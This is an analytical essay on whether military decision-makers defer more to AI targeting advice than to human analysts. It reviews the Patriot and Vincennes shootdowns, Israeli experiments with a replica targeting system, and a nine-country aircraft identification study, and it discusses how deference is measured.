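# Automation bias in military targeting: do decision-makers defer more to AI than to human analysts?

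## Target intelligence, AI advice and how deference is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers have studied it in aviation, medicine and driving. It is now a concern in war too, because armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help find people and objects to attack. The most frequently discussed cases are Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza and the US military's Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran. Official policy in both countries leaves the decision to strike with a human, but the fear is that this person will approve whatever the AI recommends.

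The fear that officers will approve AI proposals with too little scrutiny implies a comparison with human analysts that people seldom spell out. Commanders have always acted on intelligence that somebody else prepared, and they have never been able to check all of it. An officer who approves an AI's proposal with little scrutiny might have done the same if it had come from a human analyst. Finding out whether AI makes matters worse therefore requires comparing how officers treat the same information when it comes from an AI and when it comes from a person.

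Governments began addressing automation bias before it was known whether decision-makers defer more to AI than to human analysts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes two international texts that mention it. The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". In May 2025, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons included in its provisional text a call for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the same bias.

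### From collection to approval

Target intelligence is information that a person, vehicle or place is a military target, the evidence for it, and the expected harm to civilians. It starts with sources such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports. Analysts combine these into a case that, for example, a particular house is a command post, and nominate it as a target. Specialists estimate the collateral damage, meaning the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage. A legal adviser reviews the file, and a commander approves the strike, rejects it or asks for more information. Armed forces differ in the details, and they may have to complete these steps within minutes when a target is about to move.

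Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, splits this verification into stages. The force first decides which class of people or objects it may lawfully attack, such as the active members of an armed group. It then chooses a method for sorting individuals into members and non-members, such as using soldiers who meet them face to face, analysts who read files, or software. Next, it chooses which features count as signs of membership, and then it sorts the individuals. Finally, it identifies and locates the individual it means to hit. A mistake at any stage can put a civilian on the list, and the commander at the end of the process sees only some of the stages.

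A decision-support system (DSS) is software that analyses data and recommends a course of action, which a human can accept or reject. According to Wolf, a military DSS may propose targets, calculate expected collateral damage or suggest how to act, so it can enter the targeting process at several points. It differs from an autonomous weapon because a human keeps the final decision. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that this distinction reassures people too easily, because such systems already help identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions.

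The person who uses the software is often not the person who authorises the strike. In US practice for fast-moving targets, the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who approves it (Talbert 2026, *The Triage Trap*). The analyst may therefore defer to the decision-support system, and the commander may defer to the analyst, perhaps without knowing how much of the file came from a machine.

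Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, also describes a failure that falls outside automation bias. Suppose a DSS examines forty buildings and shows the commander only one. If the commander had seen several plausible targets and picked the wrong one because the software recommended it, that would be automation bias. Here the commander has no alternatives to weigh, and training in scepticism will not reveal them. Talbert would require systems to display competing hypotheses and uncertainty, even if this is slower. A study that shows an officer one recommendation and asks for a yes or a no can measure the response to that recommendation, but not the harm from options that the software filtered out beforehand.

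### Over-reliance, under-reliance and two shootdowns

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from an automated system, as when an officer approves a strike on a water truck that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when a family has moved back into a building but the software does not flag it and nobody checks. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good algorithmic advice or to prefer equally good human advice. All of these terms depend on the quality of the advice, so an officer who accepts nearly everything from a nearly faultless system is behaving sensibly.

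The usual example of an error of commission comes from the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them partly by how they fly, and guides missiles against threats. On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to respond. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

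In the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the board of inquiry named training as one of several causes. The army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The computer's criteria were also far too broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators concluded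 that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

In the second incident, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that phase of the war, of which nine hit enemy missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. Hawley, who studied the incidents for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the crews' conduct as automation bias but warns against blaming them too much. On his account, the army's own practices encouraged over-reliance on the system. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers never fully fixed the fault and training did not cover it. Crews practised fixed drills, and the army tended to put inexperienced people in key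 posts.

The Patriot cases prove less about deference than their fame suggests. Talbert writes that the crews trusted the computer over contradicting human observations, but the Ministry of Defence describes no such observation in the Tornado case. That crew had almost no evidence against the classification, and the silent transponder was consistent with it. Two out of eleven is also not the rate at which crews follow wrong advice, because calculating that rate would require counting the false classifications on which crews declined to fire. And nobody can say what the same crew would have done if a human radar operator had identified the aircraft as a missile.

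Writers on automation often discuss Patriot alongside the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. About 290 people were on the airliner. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines long-range radar, computers and missiles. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The 2026 paper by Kahn and colleagues presents the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification of an airliner.

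The official record does not support this version. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People made that judgment, and an operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast. Aegis's sensor data was accurate. Its tapes recorded a steady climb to 13,500 feet and a single IFF code of the kind that civilian aircraft transmit. Military aircraft could transmit that kind of code too, so it did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. The altitude was easy to miss because the four large screens used by the captain and the senior officers could not display it in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to read it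 off a small console display.

The false information reached the captain mostly by voice. One operator saw a military code on a separate IFF panel and announced an Iranian F-14 fighter. The investigators concluded that this operator had left the panel pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. A second crew member then reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although their own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that a person unconsciously distorts data to fit what they already expect. The captain's air defence adviser passed the report on without looking at the display in front of him. He later testified, "I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable. The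 captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than five minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at that height could still attack and this one had not answered repeated warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that a captain relying on the system's data alone "might not have engaged".

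On the Vincennes, people deferred to their colleagues. Aegis made no recommendation for anyone to reject, and the adviser who could have corrected the error did not look at the figures. The case is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which requires someone to see advice and reject it. It better illustrates that people can also place unearned trust in human sources, which is why a study of deference to AI needs a human source for comparison.

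### Two rival predictions

Patriot and Aegis in those years were rule-based air-defence systems, whose crews had minutes at most to act. An officer reading a file on a proposed target is in a different position, and theory gives no firm guidance on whether that officer will defer more to AI or to human analysts. Shereshevky, Gross and Shandler describe both possibilities in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Decision-makers may defer more to AI-generated intelligence because it seems objective and efficient, or they may prefer human assessments because AI has limits and leaves gaps in accountability.

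In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) summarise the research behind each prediction. Work on automation bias suggests that people are often overconfident in AI, while work on algorithm aversion shows that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Both findings apply to targeting. Few decisions carry higher stakes than a lethal strike, but an officer who handles dozens of strikes in a shift is also doing routine work under time pressure, and people stop checking under those conditions.

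Kahn and colleagues give three reasons why military officers especially might over-rely on a decision support system (DSS). The pace of battle pushes them to delegate, they know their own limits at that pace and may turn to a machine that seems to offer more accuracy, and the average officer may lack the technical training to see where an AI is likely to fail. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for targeting, officers might be wary of a new system at first and grow careless after seeing it perform well, in which case a study done in the first month would understate automation bias in the second year.

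The main argument that commanders would defer less to AI than to analysts is about accountability. A commander can question an analyst, ask how sure she is, remember whether she was right last time, and see her disciplined if she was negligent. Little of this is possible with software. A commander who approves a bad strike on its advice may have nobody to share the blame with, which is a reason to be careful. But if the army has bought the system, certified it and ordered its use, the commander may find it fairly easy to defend the decision by saying that the system recommended it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how a given force assigns blame, which researchers would have to observe.

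### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Studies use terms such as "trust" and "reliance" for at least three different measures. One is the label effect, which is the difference in people's decisions when the same information is attributed to an AI rather than to a human. Another is how often people follow wrong advice. A third is the level of trust people report in questionnaires.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart they can be. Suppose 400 officers look at an image and decide whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. Half of them get it right. Each officer then receives advice that contradicts their first answer, so the advice is correct only for those who were wrong. The experimenters randomly label the advice "AI" or "human analyst" and keep the wording otherwise identical, with 100 officers in each combination of first answer and label. They then record switching,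 which means changing the first answer after receiving the advice.

| Source of the advice (invented data) | Officers who switch after right advice | Officers who switch after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60% | 18% |
| Human analyst | 66% | 16% |
| Label effect (AI minus human) | −6 points | +2 points |

In total, 18% of officers abandoned a correct judgment when an AI told them to, and 16% did so when a human analyst told them to, so only 2 of the 18 percentage points are due to the adviser being a machine. The other 16 reflect whatever makes people give way to any adviser, such as doubt about their own eyesight, politeness or the wish to be done. Some of those officers might have changed their minds without any advice. Measuring how many would require another group that answers twice without advice.

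In the column for right advice, the imaginary officers switch 6 percentage points less often when the advice is labelled as AI, so they leave more good advice unused when they think a machine produced it. They therefore show slightly more over-reliance on AI when the advice is wrong, and a somewhat larger aversion to it when the advice is right. When the columns are pooled, 39% switch for the AI and 41% for the human, which looks like near-indifference and hides both effects. An experiment that gives only right advice, or only wrong advice, can measure only one of them.

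A small difference could also be due to chance. With 100 officers in each group, an observed difference of 2 points is compatible with a true effect from about −8 to +12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference at the usual 5% threshold, an experimenter would need roughly 5,500 officers per group, more than any army is likely to provide. Studies with a few hundred participants can rule out a very large label effect, but they cannot show that there is none.

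Reported trust is a less direct measure of deference. An officer may rate an AI highly and still check each of its proposals, or may call it unreliable and approve its proposals anyway because the queue is long and the aircraft are short of fuel. Trust should rise and fall with the adviser's actual reliability, so high trust is not a fault in itself. A questionnaire can show whether trust is calibrated in this way only if someone has also measured that reliability.

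The same caution applies to evidence from real wars, where public reports usually give an approval rate or the number of seconds an officer spent on each target. Suppose officers approve 95 of every 100 targets that an AI proposes. If 95 were sound and the officers rejected the other five, they judged every target correctly. If only 80 were sound, they approved at least 15 bad ones and relied on the system more than its accuracy warranted. Measuring the label effect would still require knowing how many bad targets the same officers approved when human analysts proposed them.

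## Israeli personnel deciding on strikes proposed by AI or by intelligence officers

The closest test so far of whether officers treat AI and human sources differently comes from Israel. Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa built a replica of an AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare*, appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July 2026. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI decision-support system (DSS).

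Much of the legal and ethical writing on military AI predicts that decision-makers will defer to it. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticizes scholars for often assuming this without evidence and overlooking the research on algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky writes that repetition could turn the assumption into conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true.

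### What the participants saw

Shereshevsky and colleagues planned a survey with simulated decisions, in which military personnel would assess target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. In the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the three researchers say they reconstructed the interface and functions of a system in real use, and they call the replica "high-fidelity". They do not name the system in the abstract. Armies seldom publish the screens of their targeting software, so outsiders cannot fully check how closely the replica matches the original.

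KC, a commenter on Schneier's article who had read the paper, wrote that both experiments presented strike scenarios and compared AI with human analysts. The scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. The researchers recorded whether participants approved the strike and how certain they were, and looked at how the response changed with the expected collateral damage.

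The abstract does not specify how the intelligence officers' proposals were presented, which matters as much as the design of the replica. If both groups read the same file in the same layout and only the stated source differed, the difference in approval is an effect of the label alone. If the human group instead read a conventional written report, the layout and apparent completeness of the file also differed, and some of the difference in approval might be a response to an unfamiliar screen. Shereshevsky's essay refers to a gap "between the groups", which suggests that each participant dealt with only one kind of source. That would be a strength, because people who see both labels can easily guess what the experimenter wants to know.

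"Military personnel" is a broad description in Israel. The London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* reports that Israel mobilised 360,000 reservists in the week after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, so a sample of Israeli personnel could include infantry conscripts, reservists with civilian careers and full-time intelligence officers. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay explains how participants were recruited or gives their mix of ranks and jobs.

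The mix of participants could change the result. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, a work on cybersecurity decisions, reviews research on when people prefer human judgment to an algorithm's. It lists expertise among the factors that seem to weaken such preferences, and expertise can even reverse them. If few of the 2,015 participants had ever worked on targets, the experiments are better evidence about soldiers in general than about the small number of officers who approve strikes.

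### The results and the missing numbers

In Study 1, participants approved more strikes when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when AI did, and this preference was strongest when the expected collateral damage was high. In Study 2, where participants saw source data, the gap closed. Shereshevsky writes that the more detailed information "eliminated" it, while the milder claim in the abstract is that explainable AI features reduce algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

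Neither account gives the approval rates, the effect sizes, the number of people in each experiment or the number of civilian casualties that counted as high collateral damage. The abstract's phrase "strong evidence" could describe a gap of 8 percentage points or one of 30. A 30-point gap would mean that the source of a file often decides whether a strike goes ahead, while other influences on a commander could easily outweigh an 8-point gap.

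The total sample allows a rough estimate of the effects the experiments could detect. If the experiments were equal in size, each had about 1,000 participants. Suppose half of them saw AI files and half saw human ones, each person made a single decision, and participants approved about half the strikes. The 95% margin of error on the gap in approval rates between the two groups would then be about ±6 percentage points, so a clear result in Study 1 would need a gap well above 6 points. At one level of collateral damage, with half as many people, the margin would be about ±9 points. For the change in the gap between low and high collateral damage, it would be about ±12 points. If each participant judged several scenarios, as often happens in such surveys, these margins would shrink, and a smaller effect could have produced the same confident wording.

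On the same assumptions, a measured gap of zero in Study 2 would be compatible with a true gap of up to 6 points in either direction. Finding a clear gap in only one experiment also does not prove that the source data made the difference. The researchers would have to compare the two gaps, and that comparison would have a margin of error of about 9 points. It would also help to know whether they randomly assigned people to see source data or ran the second experiment later with a new group, which might have differed in other ways.

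### Why higher collateral damage might widen the gap

Growing aversion to machines as the stakes rise could explain the effect of collateral damage. Many people seem to feel that a decision to accept civilian deaths calls for human judgment, and a commander may expect harsher blame for those deaths if the advice came from software. But the gap could also widen if officers trusted AI less than human analysts by the same small amount whatever the stakes.

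To see why, let *p* be the officer's estimate of the probability that a target is genuine. Striking a genuine target has a military value *V*, and striking a wrong one has a cost *L*. Collateral damage has a cost *C* in either case. The officer should approve when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* > 0, which is the same as *p* > (*L* + *C*) / (*V* + *L*).

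If *V* is 10 and *L* is 30, in arbitrary units, the officer needs to be at least 80% sure when *C* is 2 and at least 90% sure when *C* is 6. Suppose the officer thinks that files from human analysts are right 92% of the time and files from the AI 88% of the time. The officer then approves both files when collateral damage is low (*C* = 2), but only the human analyst's file when it is high (*C* = 6). The officer trusts the AI's files 4 percentage points less in both cases, but this changes the decision only when collateral damage is high.

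Real officers do not use a formula, but anyone who demands better evidence before risking more civilian lives is reasoning along these lines. The law of war also prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, however sure the commander is of the target. With hundreds of participants whose estimates and thresholds differ, the gap would widen gradually instead of appearing all at once.

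The two explanations have different practical consequences. If officers think the AI is less accurate, telling them its tested error rate would close the gap, or widen it if the rate was high. If they fear blame or object to machines having a part in lethal decisions, accuracy figures might do little. Researchers could separate the explanations by asking participants how likely each target was to be genuine. If their estimates were lower for AI-proposed targets by the same amount at both levels of collateral damage, the threshold would be enough to explain the pattern. The Israeli experiments did record how certain participants were about their decisions, but that doesn't show how likely they thought a target was to be genuine, since weak evidence for a target can make an officer very certain that a strike should not go ahead.

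### Whether the reluctance was a mistake

Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross call their finding algorithm aversion, a term that usually suggests an error. Whether the term fits depends partly on its definition, and *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* shows that researchers disagree about that. Some say aversion exists only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably the better option. Others count any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be superior. The Israeli result can easily meet the second definition. It meets the first only if participants had good reason to believe that the DSS was more accurate than the officers.

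Even the looser test of "equally good advice" is harder to apply than it looks, because two files with the same words can deserve different amounts of confidence, depending on how their sources might have gone wrong. A human analyst who writes that a house is a command post has usually looked at the evidence with some sense of what a command post is, while a model may have produced the same sentence from a pattern that nobody has examined. If participants believed that AI files were more often wrong, it was reasonable for them to take the label into account, and they would have been mistaken only if that belief was mistaken.

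Israeli participants could have had grounds for such a belief, since press reports about errors in the Lavender system had been public since April 2024 and might have led readers to expect mistakes from similar software. But participants who knew nothing about the real system may simply have disliked the idea of it. The approval rates would look the same in both cases. An experiment could distinguish between them by telling participants that the DSS and the intelligence officers had each been right in, for example, 90 of their last 100 nominations. If participants still preferred the officers, that would be aversion by almost any definition.

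Whether a refusal is an error also depends on its consequences. In many studies of algorithm aversion, people lose money or accuracy by ignoring a better forecast. An officer who rejects a sound target gives up a military opportunity, which may put the force's own soldiers at risk, while approving an unsound target may kill civilians. Because officers must do everything feasible to verify a target, extra caution about an untested source seems fairly sensible, especially when many civilians are nearby, though it would be safer still to apply the same caution to files prepared by human analysts.

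The experiments are good evidence that these participants did not defer more to AI than to human officers, and "no evidence of automation bias" is best read in that comparative sense. They are much weaker evidence about whether participants deferred too much to both. Detecting excessive deference to both would require scenarios in which the researchers knew the recommendation was wrong, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions any.

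### What the source data changed

Explainable AI shows users the data or reasons behind a recommendation. In Study 2, according to KC, this meant three points of source data in each scenario. Such information could plausibly shrink the label effect, because an officer who knows only that "the system" or "an analyst" has identified a target must rely mostly on the source's reputation. That reputation would matter less once the officer could look at some of the underlying evidence. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* also names the quality of the information provided as a possible influence on whether people favour or avoid algorithms.

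The gap between approval rates for AI and human proposals could have closed in several ways. Participants may have approved more AI strikes, as the phrase "reducing algorithm aversion" suggests. They may have approved fewer human ones, because seeing three thin pieces of evidence made them realise how little the intelligence officers had. Or both may have happened. The first change would increase the number of strikes and the second would reduce it, with nearly opposite consequences for civilians. Nobody can tell which occurred without approval rates for both sources in both experiments.

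According to the abstract, explanation also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, but a higher approval rate is not evidence that people thought more carefully. The next table uses invented figures to show why. In it, an AI proposes 100 sound and 100 unsound targets, and the approval rate for the same targets is 55% when human officers propose them.

| AI files (invented data) | Sound targets approved | Unsound targets approved | Approval overall |
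|---|---|---|---|
| No source data | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Source data, and officers judge better | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Source data, and officers are only more easily persuaded | 65% | 45% | 55% |

In both of the lower rows, overall approval rises from 50% to 55% and the gap with human sources closes. Officers who judge better make 50 errors in 200 decisions instead of 80, while officers who are only more easily persuaded still make 80, and five more of those errors are strikes on unsound targets. These two cases cannot be told apart from overall approval alone. Study 2 would be most useful if some files had source data that contradict the recommendation or support it poorly, and if it checked whether participants then refuse.

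Showing officers the data behind a score could help them catch some errors. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), Human Rights Watch found Israeli military publications describing methods that could link a person to an armed group through shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone or address. In Gaza, people who have fled their homes also change phones and addresses. An officer who sees only a high score has no way to notice that displacement may explain it, but might consider this, given enough time, if the data also showed "changed address four times since October".

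Explanations can also mislead. A person or software chooses the three points that appear on the screen, and a system built to justify its nomination may select the three most incriminating facts. Clive Robinson, another commenter on Schneier's article, asks how an analyst who sees only some of the input can judge whether the system is withholding the rest. Talbert describes a similar problem, in which the software filters out alternatives beforehand. Three accurate facts in favour of a strike can make a commander more confident without making the target any more likely to be genuine. Also showing the strongest evidence against the target would be a better safeguard and easy to test with the same replica.

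### Vengefulness, politics and technological literacy

According to KC's comment, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. Technological literacy was related to participants' certainty about their decisions, but KC does not make the direction clear. According to the abstract's summary, trust in military AI varies with "individual predispositions".

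The first three of these results may have little to do with trust in AI. A vengeful officer might approve more strikes whoever proposes them. To show that vengefulness affects deference to AI, the researchers would need a separate statistical test showing that it changes the gap in approval between AI and human sources. KC's summary mentions only higher approval. The researchers also could not assign people at random to be vengeful or conservative, so other differences between the participants may explain part of these associations.

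Petrova (2026) reports in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* that conservatives are more willing than liberals to accept unintended civilian deaths, whether the war involves real adversaries, strategic partners or invented countries. That fits the higher approval rate among conservative Israeli personnel. But *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, as its title indicates, links conservatism to more reluctance about AI in important decisions. If both patterns hold among soldiers, a conservative officer could approve more strikes than a liberal colleague and still be more suspicious of those an AI proposes, which an average combining the two tendencies would hide.

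If vengefulness toward the enemy makes personnel more likely to approve every kind of proposed strike, a very high approval rate during a bitter war may reflect the wish to strike as much as confidence in the software. Shereshevsky argues that deep hostility also weakens armies' moral and practical reasons for sparing some lawful targets.

### How a survey differs from a targeting unit

Shereshevsky calls this "a single study with clear limitations", asks readers to treat the findings with caution, and wants later research to identify when people rely more or less on AI. Several normal conditions of war were absent from the simulated decision, or at least do not appear in the published summaries.

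The most obvious difference from a real strike decision is that nobody would die because of a survey answer. This was probably not the only reason for the preference for human advice. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* summarises research on decisions such as hiring, medical treatment and stock price forecasts, in which people preferred to rely on humans both in hypothetical scenarios and when they made a choice after watching an algorithm perform. Still, a person who rejects advice in a survey or experiment risks little, whereas an officer who refuses a strike may be leaving a rocket crew free to fire. If real danger makes officers more willing to approve all strikes, the gap between AI and human proposals might shrink simply because officers reject few of either.

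Participants also knew that researchers were studying them. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's article wonders whether this made them behave differently, given the reports of near-automatic approval in Gaza. By the time of the study, many participants may have heard the accusation that soldiers were rubber-stamping AI targets. Those in the AI group could have guessed that the study was about this and taken care to look independent, while those in the human group faced no similar accusation. General caution would not explain the result, since it should have lowered approval for human and AI files alike. The researchers could check whether participants were reacting to the accusation by asking them afterwards what they thought the study's purpose was, or by hiding the AI question among several others.

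Time pressure and the volume of targets are probably more important. In *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, an Israeli officer describes spending about 20 seconds on a proposed target, which conflicts with the Israeli military's insistence that analysts investigate suggestions independently. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions a time limit or a long queue of files. Someone judging a few scenarios at home has time to worry about where the information came from, which is harder for an officer who has already reviewed dozens of files that shift. This pressure could also make officers careless with files prepared by humans, so a fair test would have to apply it both to officers reviewing AI proposals and to those reviewing human ones.

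Familiarity could also increase deference to AI. Lyell and Coiera's review gives reason to expect that officers may grow careless with a system they have often seen succeed, and a survey of people new to the replica would not detect this. One soldier quoted by the London Review of Books expressed "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and added that "the machine did it coldly". One soldier's remark is weaker evidence than an experiment on 2,015 people, but it shows that people in the field can trust software because it seems objective. An experiment that followed the same officers over several weeks, with regular feedback about which targets proved genuine, could test whether aversion to AI fades with use.

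A lower approval rate also does not mean fewer strikes if software proposes many more targets. Shereshevsky treats this question of scale separately from deference. The number of people at risk depends on how many files there are as well as on how the label affects the decision about each one.

In a real targeting process, officers may not know which intelligence came from AI. The NZ Herald writes that reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how intelligence had been derived. Commanders cannot discount advice for coming from AI if they don't know that it did. Any aversion to AI would then have to come from the analysts who work with the system directly, and it would protect civilians only if those analysts had the time and authority to reject the system's proposals. A requirement to mark which parts of every file came from software would be easy to introduce, and the Israeli experiments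 suggest that it could change decisions.

AI and human sources are also harder to separate in practice than they were in the experiments. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the Gospel system is said to send proposed targets to a human analyst before a commander approves or rejects them. The Israeli military says it aims for a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and the analyst's. The commander then receives a target that appears to have two independent sources. Their agreement is a good reason for more confidence if the analyst investigated the target separately, but the commander effectively has only one source if the analyst saw the AI's answer first and merely confirmed it. An experiment could add a third group whose files were approved by both the AI and an analyst, to test whether human approval removes the reluctance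 these participants felt towards the AI alone.

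## An aircraft identification experiment in nine countries

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They gave participants advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and they knew which advice was right and which was wrong. The published accounts of the later Israeli experiments mention no proposed strikes that the researchers knew to be wrong. Horowitz and Kahn preregistered their study, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, and published it in 2024.

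### One round of the task

Respondents had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They started with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback, and then did ten test rounds. In the first five test rounds, they had 10 seconds to answer and could see at least part of every feature. In the last five, they had 7 seconds and one feature was completely hidden.

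A respondent who calls an aircraft friendly might read on the next screen that an AI algorithm has identified it as an enemy. The screen also describes the algorithm, either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still in testing and training. The respondent then sees their first answer again and gives a final one. The wording is otherwise identical when the identification comes from a human analyst, so the experiment can measure the effect of attributing it to AI rather than to a person.

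The advice varied in source, description and correctness, with two versions of each, giving eight combinations. In a ninth condition, respondents learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. This condition is a weak control because it cannot show how often people change their minds without advice. Each round used one of the nine conditions at random, so nearly everyone received advice from both AI and human advisers, and those who noticed may have tried to treat them alike.

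The main measure was whether respondents switched from their first answer after receiving advice, regardless of whether the advice was right. They switched in 23% of the roughly 80,000 rounds with advice. Half of the advice was correct and half wrong, at random, so it agreed with about half of all first answers. If nobody switched when the advice agreed with them, respondents switched nearly half the time when it contradicted them. If some did, through guessing or carelessness, the true rate is lower.

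Many respondents were probably guessing. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and tossing a coin would give 2.5. It is sensible for someone that unsure to take advice from a system described as well tested. The advice was no better than a coin toss, but respondents had little chance of finding out because they received feedback only in the practice rounds.

### Effects of source, stated testing and difficulty

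People switched more often for the human analyst when the screen described both advisers as well tested, and more often for the AI when it described both as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a half-trained analyst. However, this reversal can only be slight. A large reversal would require the description to help the analyst much more than the AI, but in regressions that held other factors constant, describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the analyst.

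The average effect of the AI label is probably close to zero once rounds without advice are excluded. Another of their regressions gives a figure of 4.5 points more switching with AI advice, but it covers all 90,160 rounds, including about 10,000 in which nobody gave advice and nobody could switch. The regression counts those rounds as non-AI, which would create a gap of 4 to 5 points even if people followed both sources equally often. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar result, using data from an experiment that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022. People in that experiment received identical advice on everyday tasks under an AI or a human label, and changed their beliefs by similar amounts.

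The most skilled respondents deferred less to an AI than to a well-tested human analyst, a difference that the average doesn't show. Those with a perfect practice score switched about 24% of the time for a well-tested analyst, 20% for a well-tested AI and 16% for an AI still in testing. People who got every practice round wrong also switched about 24% of the time for the well-tested analyst, but more than 25% of the time for an AI. The skilled respondents were therefore less ready than the unskilled to follow the AI, but no less ready to follow the well-tested analyst. This is consistent with the direction of the Israeli result, and it appears among the civilians who most resemble trained operators.

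In the harder rounds, switching rose by 3.5 points after AI advice and by 4.1 points after human advice. This is reasonable, because people with one feature hidden had less evidence of their own. The label may have mattered so little overall partly because respondents always had a picture to judge for themselves. In Israel, too, the gap between AI and human sources closed when participants could see source data.

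All of these effects are small. Even with age, sex, education and country added, the regressions on switching explain at most 2% of the variation. Whether a person switched in a given round depended mostly on other things, perhaps the particular picture or guessing.

### Comparing the nine countries

The experiment surveyed about 1,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn wanted countries that had published a national AI strategy but differed in investment, region and political system. The samples represent all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represent only city dwellers. City dwellers may well know more about AI than rural people, so a difference between China and France, for example, could come partly from who took the survey.

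The regressions give each country its own baseline rate of switching, so the findings on stated testing and difficulty come from comparing people within the same country. A high rate of switching in one country could not produce these findings on its own.

The design is less suited to ranking countries by their deference to AI. Each country supplied about 4,400 rounds with AI advice and as many with human advice, so the margin of error on each country's label effect is nearly ±2 percentage points. It is somewhat larger after accounting for each person answering ten times. Small differences between countries could therefore be due to chance.

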